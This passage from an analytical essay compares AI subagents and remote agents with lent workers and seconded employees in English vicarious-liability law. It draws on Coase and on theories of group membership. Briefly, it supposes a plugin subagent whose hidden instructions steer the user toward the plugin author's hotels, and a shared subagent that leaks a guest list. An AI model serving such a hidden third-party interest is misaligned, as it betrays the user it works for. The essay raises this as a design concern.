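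It is also not always clear what the parent has created. Claude Code users can install plugins, some of which include subagent definitions. When the parent uses one of these, the software starts a new instance, but its standing instructions were written before the conversation by someone with no connection to the task. According to Anthropic, Claude Code does not let these definitions set their own permission mode or connect to their own outside services, for security reasons. The instance uses the user's allowance and follows the parent's brief, so it still looks like part of the parent's side. But if its instructions were to recommend the plugin author's hotels, the user would hardly be reassured that the parent had spawned it.

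## Workers lent by another organization, and AI agents called from outside

Employers often lend workers to other businesses, and a lent worker can take instructions from two organizations on the same day. A firm that hires a crane for a morning, for example, usually gets a driver with it. The driver's employer pays him and can dismiss him, while the hirer tells him what to lift. Similarly, when the conference agent calls the hotel chain's booking agent, the booking agent does a job for the conference agent but still belongs to the hotel chain.

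### The crane driver and the stevedores

The leading English case on lent workers is *Mersey Docks and Harbour Board v Coggins & Griffith*, which the House of Lords decided in 1946. The Board, which ran the Liverpool docks, had hired out a crane and its driver to a firm of stevedores, who load and unload ships. The driver carelessly injured a man on the quay, and the judges had to decide whether the Board or the firm was vicariously liable.

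Courts accepted that liability for a worker's negligence could pass from his usual employer to a business that borrowed him, but they assumed that only one of the two could be liable. In *Mersey Docks and Harbour Board v Coggins & Griffith* (1946), the Board hired out a crane and its driver to stevedores. Although the hire contract described the driver as the stevedores' servant, the House of Lords held the Board liable because the stevedores could tell him which cargo to pick up but not how to work the crane. Lord Porter, whom the Court of Appeal quotes in *Bunce v Postworth Ltd (t/a Skyblue)* (2005), said the question was "who is entitled to give the orders" about how the work is done. It did not matter whether anyone had given such orders, since most workers get none. The usual employer had to prove that this right had passed to the hirer, which was so hard that liability almost never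 moved.

The test is who could have prevented the careless act. This is a sensible way to choose between two defendants, but it does not show which organization the driver belonged to.

### Two employers for one careless act

The assumption that only one employer could be liable lasted for about 180 years, until *Viasystems v Thermal Transfer* (2005). The main contractor installing air conditioning in Viasystems' factory gave the ducting work to Darwell, which got its labour from another firm, CAT. According to Pinsent Masons' *Viasystems v Thermal Transfer*, CAT supplied a fitter, Mr Megson, and a fitter's mate, Mr Strang. Both worked under Mr Horsley, whom Darwell had engaged. Strang crawled through a section of ducting, broke part of the sprinkler system and flooded the factory.

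The trial judge held only CAT liable. The Court of Appeal found that no earlier decision required it to choose between CAT and Darwell, and it held both liable. Tettenborn (2005), in *Two employers*, reported that the two had to share liability equally.

Only two judges sat in *Viasystems (Tyneside) Ltd v Thermal Transfer (Northern) Ltd and others*, and they gave different reasons. Lord Justice May kept the *Mersey Docks* question of who was entitled to give orders about how to do the work, and so to prevent the accident. He found that both firms were, since Megson and Horsley could each have told Strang to stay out of the duct. But he thought two businesses would not often have equal control.

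Lord Justice Rix doubted that vicarious liability should depend on control alone. He thought its purpose was to make businesses pay for harm done by activities they set in motion and profit from, because they can spread the cost through prices and insurance. He therefore asked whether the worker was "so much a part of the work, business or organisation of both employers" that it was just for both to answer for him.

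Rix's test is close to Denning's "part and parcel", extended to two organizations at once. It gives a better answer than May's test for a surgeon on the rotas of two hospitals, neither of which can tell her how to operate. But Rix's wording makes membership depend partly on whether liability would be just. That suits a court deciding who pays, but it makes the test less useful for deciding only whether one thing is part of another.

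### A welder with no employer

A few months before *Viasystems*, the same court heard the appeal of Mr Bunce, a welder who worked for railway maintenance companies through an agency called Skyblue and was an employee of neither the agency nor its clients. In his last 52 weeks he worked on 142 assignments, most for Carillion Rail and 39 for other companies. Skyblue paid him and gave him training and tools, but on site he followed the client's supervisors. When Skyblue ended the arrangement after complaints about his work, he claimed unfair dismissal. The employment tribunal found that he was not an employee of Skyblue or Carillion Rail, and he appealed only about Skyblue.

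His contract with Skyblue required him to accept the client's directions. His lawyer argued that the right of control therefore began with Skyblue, which had delegated it to the client. Lord Justice Keene replied that the legal question had always been who in reality has the power to control what a worker does and how. On site that was the client, so Skyblue could not be his employer.

The High Court of Australia later drew the opposite conclusion from a similar clause in *Personnel Contracting*, where the labourer's promise to cooperate with the builder helped make him the agency's employee. The Australian reading seems better on this point, since an agency that can send a worker to take someone's orders and call him back at any time has considerable power over him. Keene accepted that his decision left a growing number of agency workers without full employment rights, but thought only Parliament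 could change this.

*Bunce* and *Viasystems* are compatible because they concerned different rights. An unfair dismissal claim requires a contract of service with a particular employer, but the owner of a flooded factory needs to show only a close enough relationship between the careless worker and the defendant. Two organizations can therefore both be liable for harm a lent worker causes, even if he cannot claim unfair dismissal against either.

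### The seconded traders

Rix's test decided a dispute about two traders in carbon allowances, which are permits to emit carbon dioxide. According to the Court of Appeal's judgment in *Natwest Markets Plc v Bilta (UK) Ltd* (2021), they were employed by RBS SEEL, a company in a joint venture between the Royal Bank of Scotland (RBS) and Sempra Energy, which seconded them to RBS to trade on the bank's behalf. In summer 2009, fraudsters used the carbon market to steal more than £44 million in value added tax. Liquidators of companies caught up in the fraud sued both the bank and the employer, claiming that the traders had turned a blind eye to it.

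The trial judge found the traders dishonest and called the facts a "paradigm case" for holding two businesses vicariously liable. According to Latham & Watkins' *For Fear of Learning an Inconvenient Truth* (2020), his reasons were that RBS SEEL supervised and controlled the traders as their legal employer, while the bank had authorized them to trade for it and could forbid particular trades.

The Court of Appeal set aside the findings of dishonesty after a 19-month delay in the trial judgment. One Essex Court's *NatWest Markets plc and Mercuria Energy Europe Trading Limited v Bilta* reports that the court ordered a retrial before another judge. But the court upheld the ruling on vicarious liability, so both businesses would be liable for any dishonesty established at the retrial. The employer had argued that it had lent the traders so completely that only the bank should be responsible. According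 to Brown, Farr and Li, the court replied that such a complete transfer would be very rare and that no reported case had found one.

The traders' work could not be divided as the court divided the engineer's book in *Stevenson Jordan*, because each trade was the bank's, and making it was also the job RBS SEEL employed the traders to do.

### Relationships "akin to employment"

In the cases about the fitter's mate and the traders, each worker had an ordinary employer, and the dispute was about whether another business was liable too. Courts have also held organizations liable for people they did not employ at all, and integration has been part of their reasoning.

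The UK Supreme Court's *The Catholic Child Welfare Society and others v Various Claimants* (2012), usually called the *Christian Brothers* case, concerned a residential school for boys in Yorkshire. In a group action, 170 men alleged that they were abused there between 1958 and 1992, most of them by teachers who belonged to a Catholic order, the Institute of the Brothers of the Christian Schools. The school's managers employed these teachers and accepted vicarious liability, but argued that the Institute should be liable too, although it had never owned the school.

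Lord Phillips, writing for a unanimous court, preferred Rix's approach to May's and considered the brothers' relationship with the Institute separately from their jobs at the school. He held that it was "akin to that between an employer and an employee". The Institute had a hierarchy like a company's, it sent the brothers to teach, teaching was its mission, and its rules covered how they should behave with pupils. The brothers were bound by vows instead of a contract, and they gave the Institute their earnings instead of being paid by it, but Phillips thought these differences made the relationship closer than employment.

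The Court of Appeal had compared the brothers with members of a professional body, who do not act on its behalf when they take a job. Phillips replied that the Institute existed to teach boys, as the brothers were doing, and not to train teachers or give them a status. The distinction is useful because an organization can shape how people work everywhere without the work being its own. The Football Association accredits referees, but that does not make every match part of its business.

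Phillips relied on a judgment from earlier that year about a parish priest. Lord Justice Ward had found the priest "part and parcel" of the Catholic Church and integrated into its organization, even though the bishop had little say in his daily work. Ward thought the tests for unfair dismissal or tax were inappropriate for vicarious liability. He used Denning's phrase, by then sixty years old, to decide whether someone who was plainly not an ordinary employee should be treated like one.

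### The limits set by later cases

The new approach left it unclear whether organizations were also liable for independent contractors. In *Barclays Bank plc v Various Claimants* (2020), the UK Supreme Court held that they are not. Barclays had required job applicants to pass a medical examination and sent them to Dr Gordon Bates, who saw them at his home. After his death, 126 people claimed damages from the bank, alleging that he had sexually assaulted them.

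Lower courts had held the bank liable. There was some evidence of integration, since Barclays made the appointments, chose the questions and supplied a form with its name at the top. But Dr Bates had other patients and clients, received a fee for each report and could refuse an examination. Lady Hale concluded that he was in business on his own account. She remarked that a bank also makes arrangements with its window cleaners and auditors. A court needs to go through the factors in the *Christian Brothers* case only when it is unclear whether someone runs an independent business.

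In *BXB* (2023), a woman sued the Jehovah's Witnesses over a rape by a former elder. The UK Supreme Court accepted that an elder's relationship with the organization was akin to employment, but held that the rape was not closely enough connected with his role. According to Kennedys' *J D Wetherspoon win vicarious liability appeal*, *BXB*'s factors for such a relationship include payment, control, appointment and termination, and how integral the work is. Integration is therefore still a factor in English law, but it cannot make an organization liable for a true independent contractor.

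The Court of Appeal applied these rules to lent workers in 2026, after door staff from a security firm, Risk Solutions, assaulted someone at a Wetherspoon pub. It held that Wetherspoon was not vicariously liable. The security firm managed its own staff, and Schofield Sweeney's *Wetherspoons avoids vicarious liability for the actions of independent contractor door staff* adds that they wore uniforms with the firm's logo. In *Hawley v Luminar* (2006), a nightclub's doormen also worked for an outside firm, but they wore the club's uniform and took instructions from its night manager. Weightmans notes that they formed part of the club's hierarchy, and the court treated the club as their temporary employer. An outside firm's worker can thus become part of the client's organization, but only if the client takes over much of what an employer does.

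### What a remote agent reveals

The conference agent could reach the hotel chain's booking agent through the Agent2Agent protocol. Under the protocol, an agent's operator publishes an "agent card", a short file that describes what the agent can do, where to reach it and how a caller must identify itself. The conference agent reads the card and sends a message, such as a request for eighty rooms on certain dates. The booking agent can answer immediately or open a task whose status the conference agent can follow. It can ask for missing details, and it returns the finished work as an "artifact", such as a file confirming the reservations.

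The protocol does not require either agent to reveal its memory, tools or internal reasoning. The conference agent does not learn which model the booking agent runs on, what standing instructions it has, or whether it just offered another caller a lower price. The conference agent can ask the booking agent to cancel the task, but the booking agent may be unable to.

A parent may see almost as little of a spawned subagent's work as of an outside agent's. Lord Porter's distinction between giving orders and being entitled to give them can also be applied to access. A spawned subagent's history stays on the parent's side, whereas the hotel chain keeps the booking agent's history and decides whether anyone outside may see it. Shared context is better evidence of membership if it includes everything the parent's side is entitled to see, not only what the parent received.

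Blycha and colleagues point out that current protocols can establish that an agent exists and has technical permission to act, but not who is legally responsible for it or whether anyone validly gave it authority.

### One translation agent and three parents

Suppose a translation company runs a single agent that completes 1,000 jobs a month for three customers, each with its own parent agent. The conference agent orders 10 jobs, such as a Portuguese version of the programme, and sends only the text. A hospital group's agent orders translations of 290 patient leaflets and also sends a list of approved medical terms. A publisher's agent orders translations of 700 novel chapters. It sends long notes on characters and style, gives the translation agent a login to its manuscript store, and comments on each chapter.

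The publisher's agent gives the translation agent far more background than the conference agent gives its own venue subagent, and this shared context is a good reason to count the translation agent as part of the publisher's agent. But clients often brief outside firms at length too, and the publisher's agent still cannot read the translation agent's memory of the hospital.

Task embedding gives two answers, depending on whether we look at the job or the agent. Each job is fully embedded in the task of the parent that ordered it. The Portuguese programme, for example, is useless to anyone but the conference. The same is true of a wedding dress altered for one bride, yet the dressmaker is nobody's employee. Of all the agent's work, only 1 per cent is for the conference agent, while 70 per cent is for the publisher's agent.

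Resource dependence separates the translation agent from all three parents more clearly. The publisher supplies one login, while the translation company supplies the computing, the standing instructions, the dictionaries and the memory of past work, and bears the loss if it quotes too low. If the publisher left, the agent would have much less to do, but the company would still have its translation business. The agent closely resembles Dr Bates, with his portfolio of clients, so it seems to be an outsider to all three parents, including the publisher's.

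The translation agent could become part of the publisher's side if, for example, the translation company set up a separate copy that worked only for the publisher, used the publisher's tools and computing, followed instructions that the publisher's agent could rewrite, and kept its history where the publisher could read it. The copy would then resemble the nightclub's doormen, whose firm still employed them while the club ran their work. If the translation company could also read the history and stop the copy, the copy would be more like the traders and would probably be part of both sides.

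### A subagent with two parents

The translation agent serves its three parents in separate jobs, but a subagent can also do one job for two parents. Suppose a music festival is in the same town on the same weekend as the conference, and the two events' agents decide to share shuttle buses. They set up one subagent to write a single timetable. Each parent pays half the computing cost, and each can message the subagent or stop it.

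If the subagent omits the last train, it strands both delegates and festival-goers. Either parent could have corrected the omission, so May's test points to both. So does Rix's, because the timetable is a necessary step in both tasks and the subagent has no other work. Something can be part of two things, as a wall between two houses is part of both. But a record of which agent spawned the subagent might name only one of the two parents.

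Shared membership creates a risk of disclosure. The conference agent may not give the guest list to outsiders, but if it copies the list into the bus subagent's brief, the festival's agent could get it by asking the subagent. The conference agent therefore cannot treat the subagent as entirely internal, even though the subagent is part of it.

The two parents may also disagree, as when the festival wants the last bus at two in the morning and the conference wants it at eleven. Blycha and colleagues raise a similar problem about the chain of command when several agents of one organization conflict. The *Christian Brothers* case has a human example. In 1965 a reorganization of the Institute led three brothers, including the headmaster, to resign from the school, and the managers accepted their replacements with some reluctance. The Institute got its way, but the brothers had still been the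 school's teachers until they left. Likewise, if one parent gets its way about the buses, the subagent does not necessarily belong to that parent alone.

### A subagent on another company's model

A subagent that runs on another company's model can look like a remote agent, because in both cases the parent sends its request to someone else's computers. Suppose the conference agent runs on one company's model and spawns its venue subagent on a cheaper model from a competitor. The competitor provides the computing, and the way it trained the model affects everything the subagent writes.

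The parent's side writes the brief and the standing instructions, chooses the tools, keeps the history and pays for each request. The model company has no venue business that the shortlist could be part of. Its position is a little like that of Skyblue, the agency that trained and equipped the welder while the client directed the work. In one respect it is closer to the Institute's, because the model follows its developer's rules for every customer, as the brothers followed theirs at an outside school. If those rules require the model to refuse certain requests, the parent usually cannot overrule them. Phillips's reply about professional bodies probably answers this point. The Institute's rules served its own mission of teaching boys, whereas comparing venues is not the model company's mission, however much its training affects the result. Who runs the agent therefore matters more than who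 owns the model.

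## Can an employment test show what is part of an agent?

A plumber who works for herself may take on an apprentice. He is her employee, but he isn't part of her in the way her hand is. If he is part of anything, it is her plumbing business. Courts seldom need this distinction, because most employers are companies, and "she works for the bank" sounds much like "she is part of the bank". The distinction matters for a parent agent, because "the conference agent" can mean either the one model that took the user's request or everything that works on the conference under that model's direction.

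Even a perfect test of who is an employee would therefore not settle whether an employee is part of the employer. Economists and philosophers have studied some of this question.

### Direction in place of prices

Coase (1937), in *The Nature of the Firm*, asked why firms exist. Economists described production as coordinated by prices, so if one kind of work starts to pay better, workers move to it. Coase pointed out that inside a firm, a worker moves from one department to another because someone orders him to. In his view, what distinguishes a firm is that a manager's direction replaces prices.

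Coase's explanation was that using a market has costs, because a buyer has to find out prices and negotiate a contract for each purchase. An employer replaces many such contracts with one, in which the worker agrees to obey directions "within certain limits" in return for pay. The contract states only the limits, which suits an employer who knows she will need help next month but doesn't yet know what kind. In a footnote, Coase added that a contract with no limits would be voluntary slavery, which the law would not enforce.

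Directing people has costs too. As a firm takes on more work, its managers make more mistakes, especially if the tasks are different or done far apart. In Coase's theory, a firm grows until organizing one more transaction inside it costs as much as buying the same thing on the market or leaving it to another firm.

Coase wanted his definition of a firm to match the ordinary meaning of the word, so he compared it with the law of master and servant. According to the textbook he used, a master may tell a servant when to work, what to do and how to do it. Coase concluded that direction was the essence of both the firm and the master-servant relationship. He added that the two were not identical, because a firm may also control other people's property.

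This agreement is limited support, because Coase's account of the firm and the law of his time both relied on direction. The control test still dominated the law in 1937, and judges later stopped treating control as decisive.

Coase thought there could be more or less direction, and he did not expect a sharp line around the firm. He mentioned weavers in Lancashire who rented power and workshop space and got their looms and yarn on credit. Latimer, the concrete driver who bought his lorry on credit, was in a similar position. Coase could have called him partly inside the firm, but MacKenna had to decide whether or not he was an employee.

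### To spawn or to buy

A parent agent that needs a shortlist of venues may be able to either spawn a subagent or pay an outside service. Suppose spawning a subagent costs 60 cents per shortlist, including the tokens the parent spends writing the brief and checking the result. An outside service charges 30 cents per shortlist, but the parent must first spend 50 cents finding it and agreeing on terms. Spawning is cheaper for one shortlist, at 60 cents against 80, but buying is cheaper for ten, at $3.50 against $6.

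The shortlist is the same in both cases, so task embedding cannot show which side of the boundary the helper is on.

Rules can also move the boundary. Coase's example was a sales tax, which applies to a purchase but not to the same work done inside a firm, and so encourages firms to grow. A user who forbids an agent to share the guest list with outsiders has a similar effect, because the agent must then use its own subagents for any work that needs the list. Coase's account of managers' mistakes applies to agents too. Anthropic's early lead agents grew well past the efficient size by using dozens of subagents for a simple question.

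On Coase's definition, the venue subagent is inside the conference agent's "firm" because it follows its parent's instructions and charges it no price. The hotel chain's booking agent is outside because it quotes a price for rooms. The subagent is still inside even though the user's side buys computing from the company that runs the model, just as a factory that buys electricity still directs its own production.

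The short life of a subagent fits Coase's theory badly. He thought firms arise where very short contracts would be unsatisfactory, and a subagent that gets a full brief and ends after ten minutes looks like an extremely short contract. But short contracts are a nuisance mainly because someone has to negotiate each one. A parent can use a subagent as briefly as it would a service bought on the market, without negotiating.

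Coase's firm also includes machines and materials, which a manager directs along with people, so a search program that runs on the user's computer is as much inside the boundary as the subagent that uses it. Coase was explaining where firms end, so he didn't need to separate the workers inside from the tools.

### Members as parts

Mereology is the study of parts and wholes. In *Social Mereology* (2018), Hawley defended the view that a committee or a band is a single material object and that its members are literally parts of it.

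Critics had objected that this proves too much. If a judge is part of the United States Supreme Court, and his arm is part of him, then his arm is part of the Court. Hawley accepted that conclusion, and thought the most plausible count of arms that are parts of the Court was eighteen. But an arm has no vote, so it is not a member. Every member of a group is a part of it, but many parts are not members, and what distinguishes members from other parts varies from group to group. She compared this with a dog, whose organs and molecules are all parts of it, but where physiologists rather than philosophers explain which parts are organs.

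Groups decide who counts as a member by their own rules. The Institute of Philosophy in London admits both individuals and university departments. A professor whose department has joined is not automatically a member, although on Hawley's view he is part of the Institute. Some so-called members, however, are not parts. The members of an ordinary gym are "just customers with contracts". The conference agent may likewise have a "member account" with the hotel chain and be only a customer.

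Hawley's account allows a subagent to be a part, but it can't show that any particular subagent is one. On that account, members are parts, so we first need to know who the members are. For an agent, its user's or developer's decisions would presumably play the role of the Institute's rules. A tool could be a part without being a member. Hawley suggested that "the university" may refer to an object made up only of people or to a larger one that includes buildings and equipment. The search program could be part of a similar larger object.

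Another difficulty is that Hawley's groups are made of people, who take up space, while a running subagent is a process on chips that may be serving thousands of other users at the same time. We can hardly say that those chips are part of the conference agent. It seems better to say that one process is part of another, as a programmer would say that a routine is part of a larger program, but that goes beyond what Hawley argued.

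### What makes someone a member

Strohmaier, in *Group Membership and Parthood* (2019), proposed that membership is parthood plus further restrictions. Collins, in *Organizations as Wrongdoers* (2023), was more specific about who counts as a member, because she wanted to explain how an organization can be to blame and what follows for the people in it.

Collins describes an organization as people filling the roles in a structure. Its members must treat its decisions as normally settling what they do in their role, whatever they privately think. They must also have some established way of influencing those decisions, and they must carry them out, so that what they do counts as the organization's conduct. A bank's directors, ordinary employees and shareholders are members, but mortgage brokers who sell for more than one bank are not.

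This list does not match employment law, since shareholders are not employees as such. But it excludes the brokers for much the same reason a court might call them independent contractors.

The venue subagent meets the first condition fairly well, because it lets the brief settle what it should look for. The booking agent lets the hotel chain's decisions settle what it should do, but treats the conference agent's messages as requests. The second condition is harder to apply. The subagent's report influences what the parent does next, but so do a search program's results. If influence means more than supplying information, a subagent might still qualify by reporting that no venue fits the budget and suggesting another weekend.

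Collins's *Who Does Wrong When an Organisation Does Wrong?* illustrates the third condition with the example of a soldier. If she practises with weapons off duty, for her own reasons and without army resources, she is not carrying out an action of the United States. If she trains because of an order, or with army equipment, she probably is. The more an action depends on the organization's decisions, procedures and resources, the more reason there is to attribute it to the organization. The venue subagent depends on its parent for all three.

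A tool may depend on them just as much. Collins has an answer to this, because in her account collective agents are made up of agents. She discusses two theories of what an agent is. Under the first, an agent has internal states that work as beliefs and desires do, as when a belief that there is ice cream in the freezer sends someone to the freezer. Under the second, an agent is something whose behaviour an observer can best explain and predict by attributing beliefs and desires to it. Collins requires organizations to satisfy both theories.

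The subagent plausibly counts as an agent under the second theory, because the easiest way to predict its next search is to suppose that it is trying to find a large, cheap building. Nobody needs to suppose this about the search program. The first theory is harder to check, and Collins acknowledged a worry that it would count complex robots as agents. But requiring members to be agents at least gives a reason to separate a subagent from a tool. Answering MacKenna's question about the other parts of an organization seemed to require such a reason, and the employment tests could not provide one.

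On Hawley's and Collins's accounts, a worker is part of the group, not part of the person in charge. So if the venue subagent is part of anything, it is part of the system that it and its parent form together, just as the apprentice is part of the plumbing business.

### A worker made for the task

An employee was a person before she signed the contract, wants things her employer doesn't, and can resign. The limits in Coase's employment contract presuppose this, because they mark off the part of her life that she has agreed to let her employer direct. A subagent exists only because its parent needed something done, and it usually has no life outside that task that needs protecting. One might conclude that a test for employees doesn't apply to subagents.

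But these differences are mostly reasons to doubt that an *employee* is literally a part. A cook goes home at night and may take a job across the road, so we hesitate to call her part of the restaurant. If integration can make her a part anyway, it ought to be enough for a subagent, where we have fewer reasons for doubt.

One weakness of this reply is that a hammer has no outside life either. Lacking one makes it easier for something to be a part, but doesn't show that it is one. A red blood cell may be a better comparison than a cook, since the body makes it for one job and replaces it after about four months. But biology offers little guidance on a part that works for two bodies or that one body hires from another, while courts have decided many such cases about workers. The employment comparison is most useful for less typical helpers, such as the bus subagent with two parents or a copy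 of the translation agent that works only for one publisher.

### One answer or several

A person's legal status can change with the purpose of the law, as it can between overtime and tax law in the United States. Whether one thing is part of another does not seem to depend on purpose in this way. For example, a wheel is either part of a car or not, regardless of why someone wants to know.

One reply draws on Hawley's remarks about location. A person may have one official location for voting and another for tax, and may owe tax in two places. She is still one person in one physical location, with several legal relations to places. Similarly, a worker could have one position in an organization and several legal statuses that depend on it.

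The comparison helps explain why the law need not be inconsistent, but it also shows the limits of legal status as evidence. A tax return is often a good clue to where someone is, but not when she is on holiday. Likewise, a finding that someone is an employee for overtime pay is only a clue to her place in the organization, and the facts behind the finding are better evidence. Courts in different areas of law consider many of the same facts and disagree mainly about how much each one matters, so we can use the facts without adopting any court's threshold.

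Parthood also probably doesn't need a single answer here. Hawley's two universities, one with buildings and one without, each have definite parts, but we can be talking about either one. "The conference agent" is ambiguous in the same way. A user who says not to share the guest list with outsiders probably means anyone beyond the system that works for him, so the venue subagent is inside. A programmer who wants to know why the agent still has the old city in its notes means the parent alone, without the subagent. They agree on the facts but mean different wholes because they have different purposes. Once it is clear which whole is meant, the facts determine what is in it.

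Because the answer depends on the purpose of the question, an employment test can't identify one true boundary for every agent. The answer still isn't arbitrary, since no ordinary reading of the user's instruction makes the hotel chain's booking agent part of the user's agent.

### A question that nearly always gets the same answer

Asking whether a spawned subagent is in business on its own account has the same defect MacGuigan found in the Tax Court's question. The answer is nearly always the same, because subagents almost never have a business of their own. A hammer doesn't have one either, so lacking a business doesn't show that a subagent is part of its parent.

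Suppose a company's agents used 1,000 helpers last month, 900 spawned and 100 remote. Of the spawned helpers, 899 have no separate business behind them, and one is a subagent from a plugin whose instructions favour the plugin author's hotels. Of the remote agents, 98 serve other customers, and two are copies that outside firms have dedicated to this company and put under its control.

In this invented example, the own-account question separates the two groups very well, but so does a quick look at the spawning records. The two methods disagree on only three of the 1,000 helpers. Asking the question about all 1,000 would be wasteful, but it gives the better answer on those three because answering it requires looking at whose interests the helper's work serves. The spawning record would just list the plugin subagent as internal.

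We cannot use the question to rank the other 899 spawned subagents by how closely each is tied to its parent. The answer is the same for a fork that has the parent's whole conversation and a fresh subagent with a two-line brief. To rank them, we have to look at other facts, such as what each can see and whether the parent can correct it.

### Parts that are agents themselves

A worker inside an organization can still be a separate agent. Collins described a civil servant who campaigns against a new coal mine at weekends and helps to permit it on Monday. The permission is Australia's action, but she still has her own view of it. So finding that a subagent is part of a larger system does not settle whether there is one agent, two, or three, counting the system itself. Arbel and colleagues, in *How to Count AIs*, would look at how the agents' goals are connected, which is a different question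 from the one an employment test addresses.

A system can also reach a conclusion that none of its parts reached. Collins illustrated this with a committee deciding whether to give a lecturer a permanent post. The same thing could happen if the conference agent spawned three subagents to assess one venue and followed the majority on each question.

| | Large enough? | Affordable? | Accessible? | Book it? |
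|---|---|---|---|---|
| First subagent | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Second subagent | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Third subagent | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

Each subagent is consistent, since it rejects the venue for one defect. But the system reports that the venue meets all three requirements and still rejects it. In Collins's example, the committee treats the lecturer unjustly, although each member may have voted reasonably on the evidence. The mistake comes from the procedure, which didn't require the members to discuss his teaching, research and service before they voted. The three subagents could not have discussed the venue either if they had no way to message one another.

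An employment test would correctly classify all three subagents as integral to the conference agent's work, but this does not explain the rejection. To explain it, the user has to treat the subagents as separate judges whose judgments the system combined badly. He doesn't need to count them if he only wants to know whether they were allowed to see the guest list.
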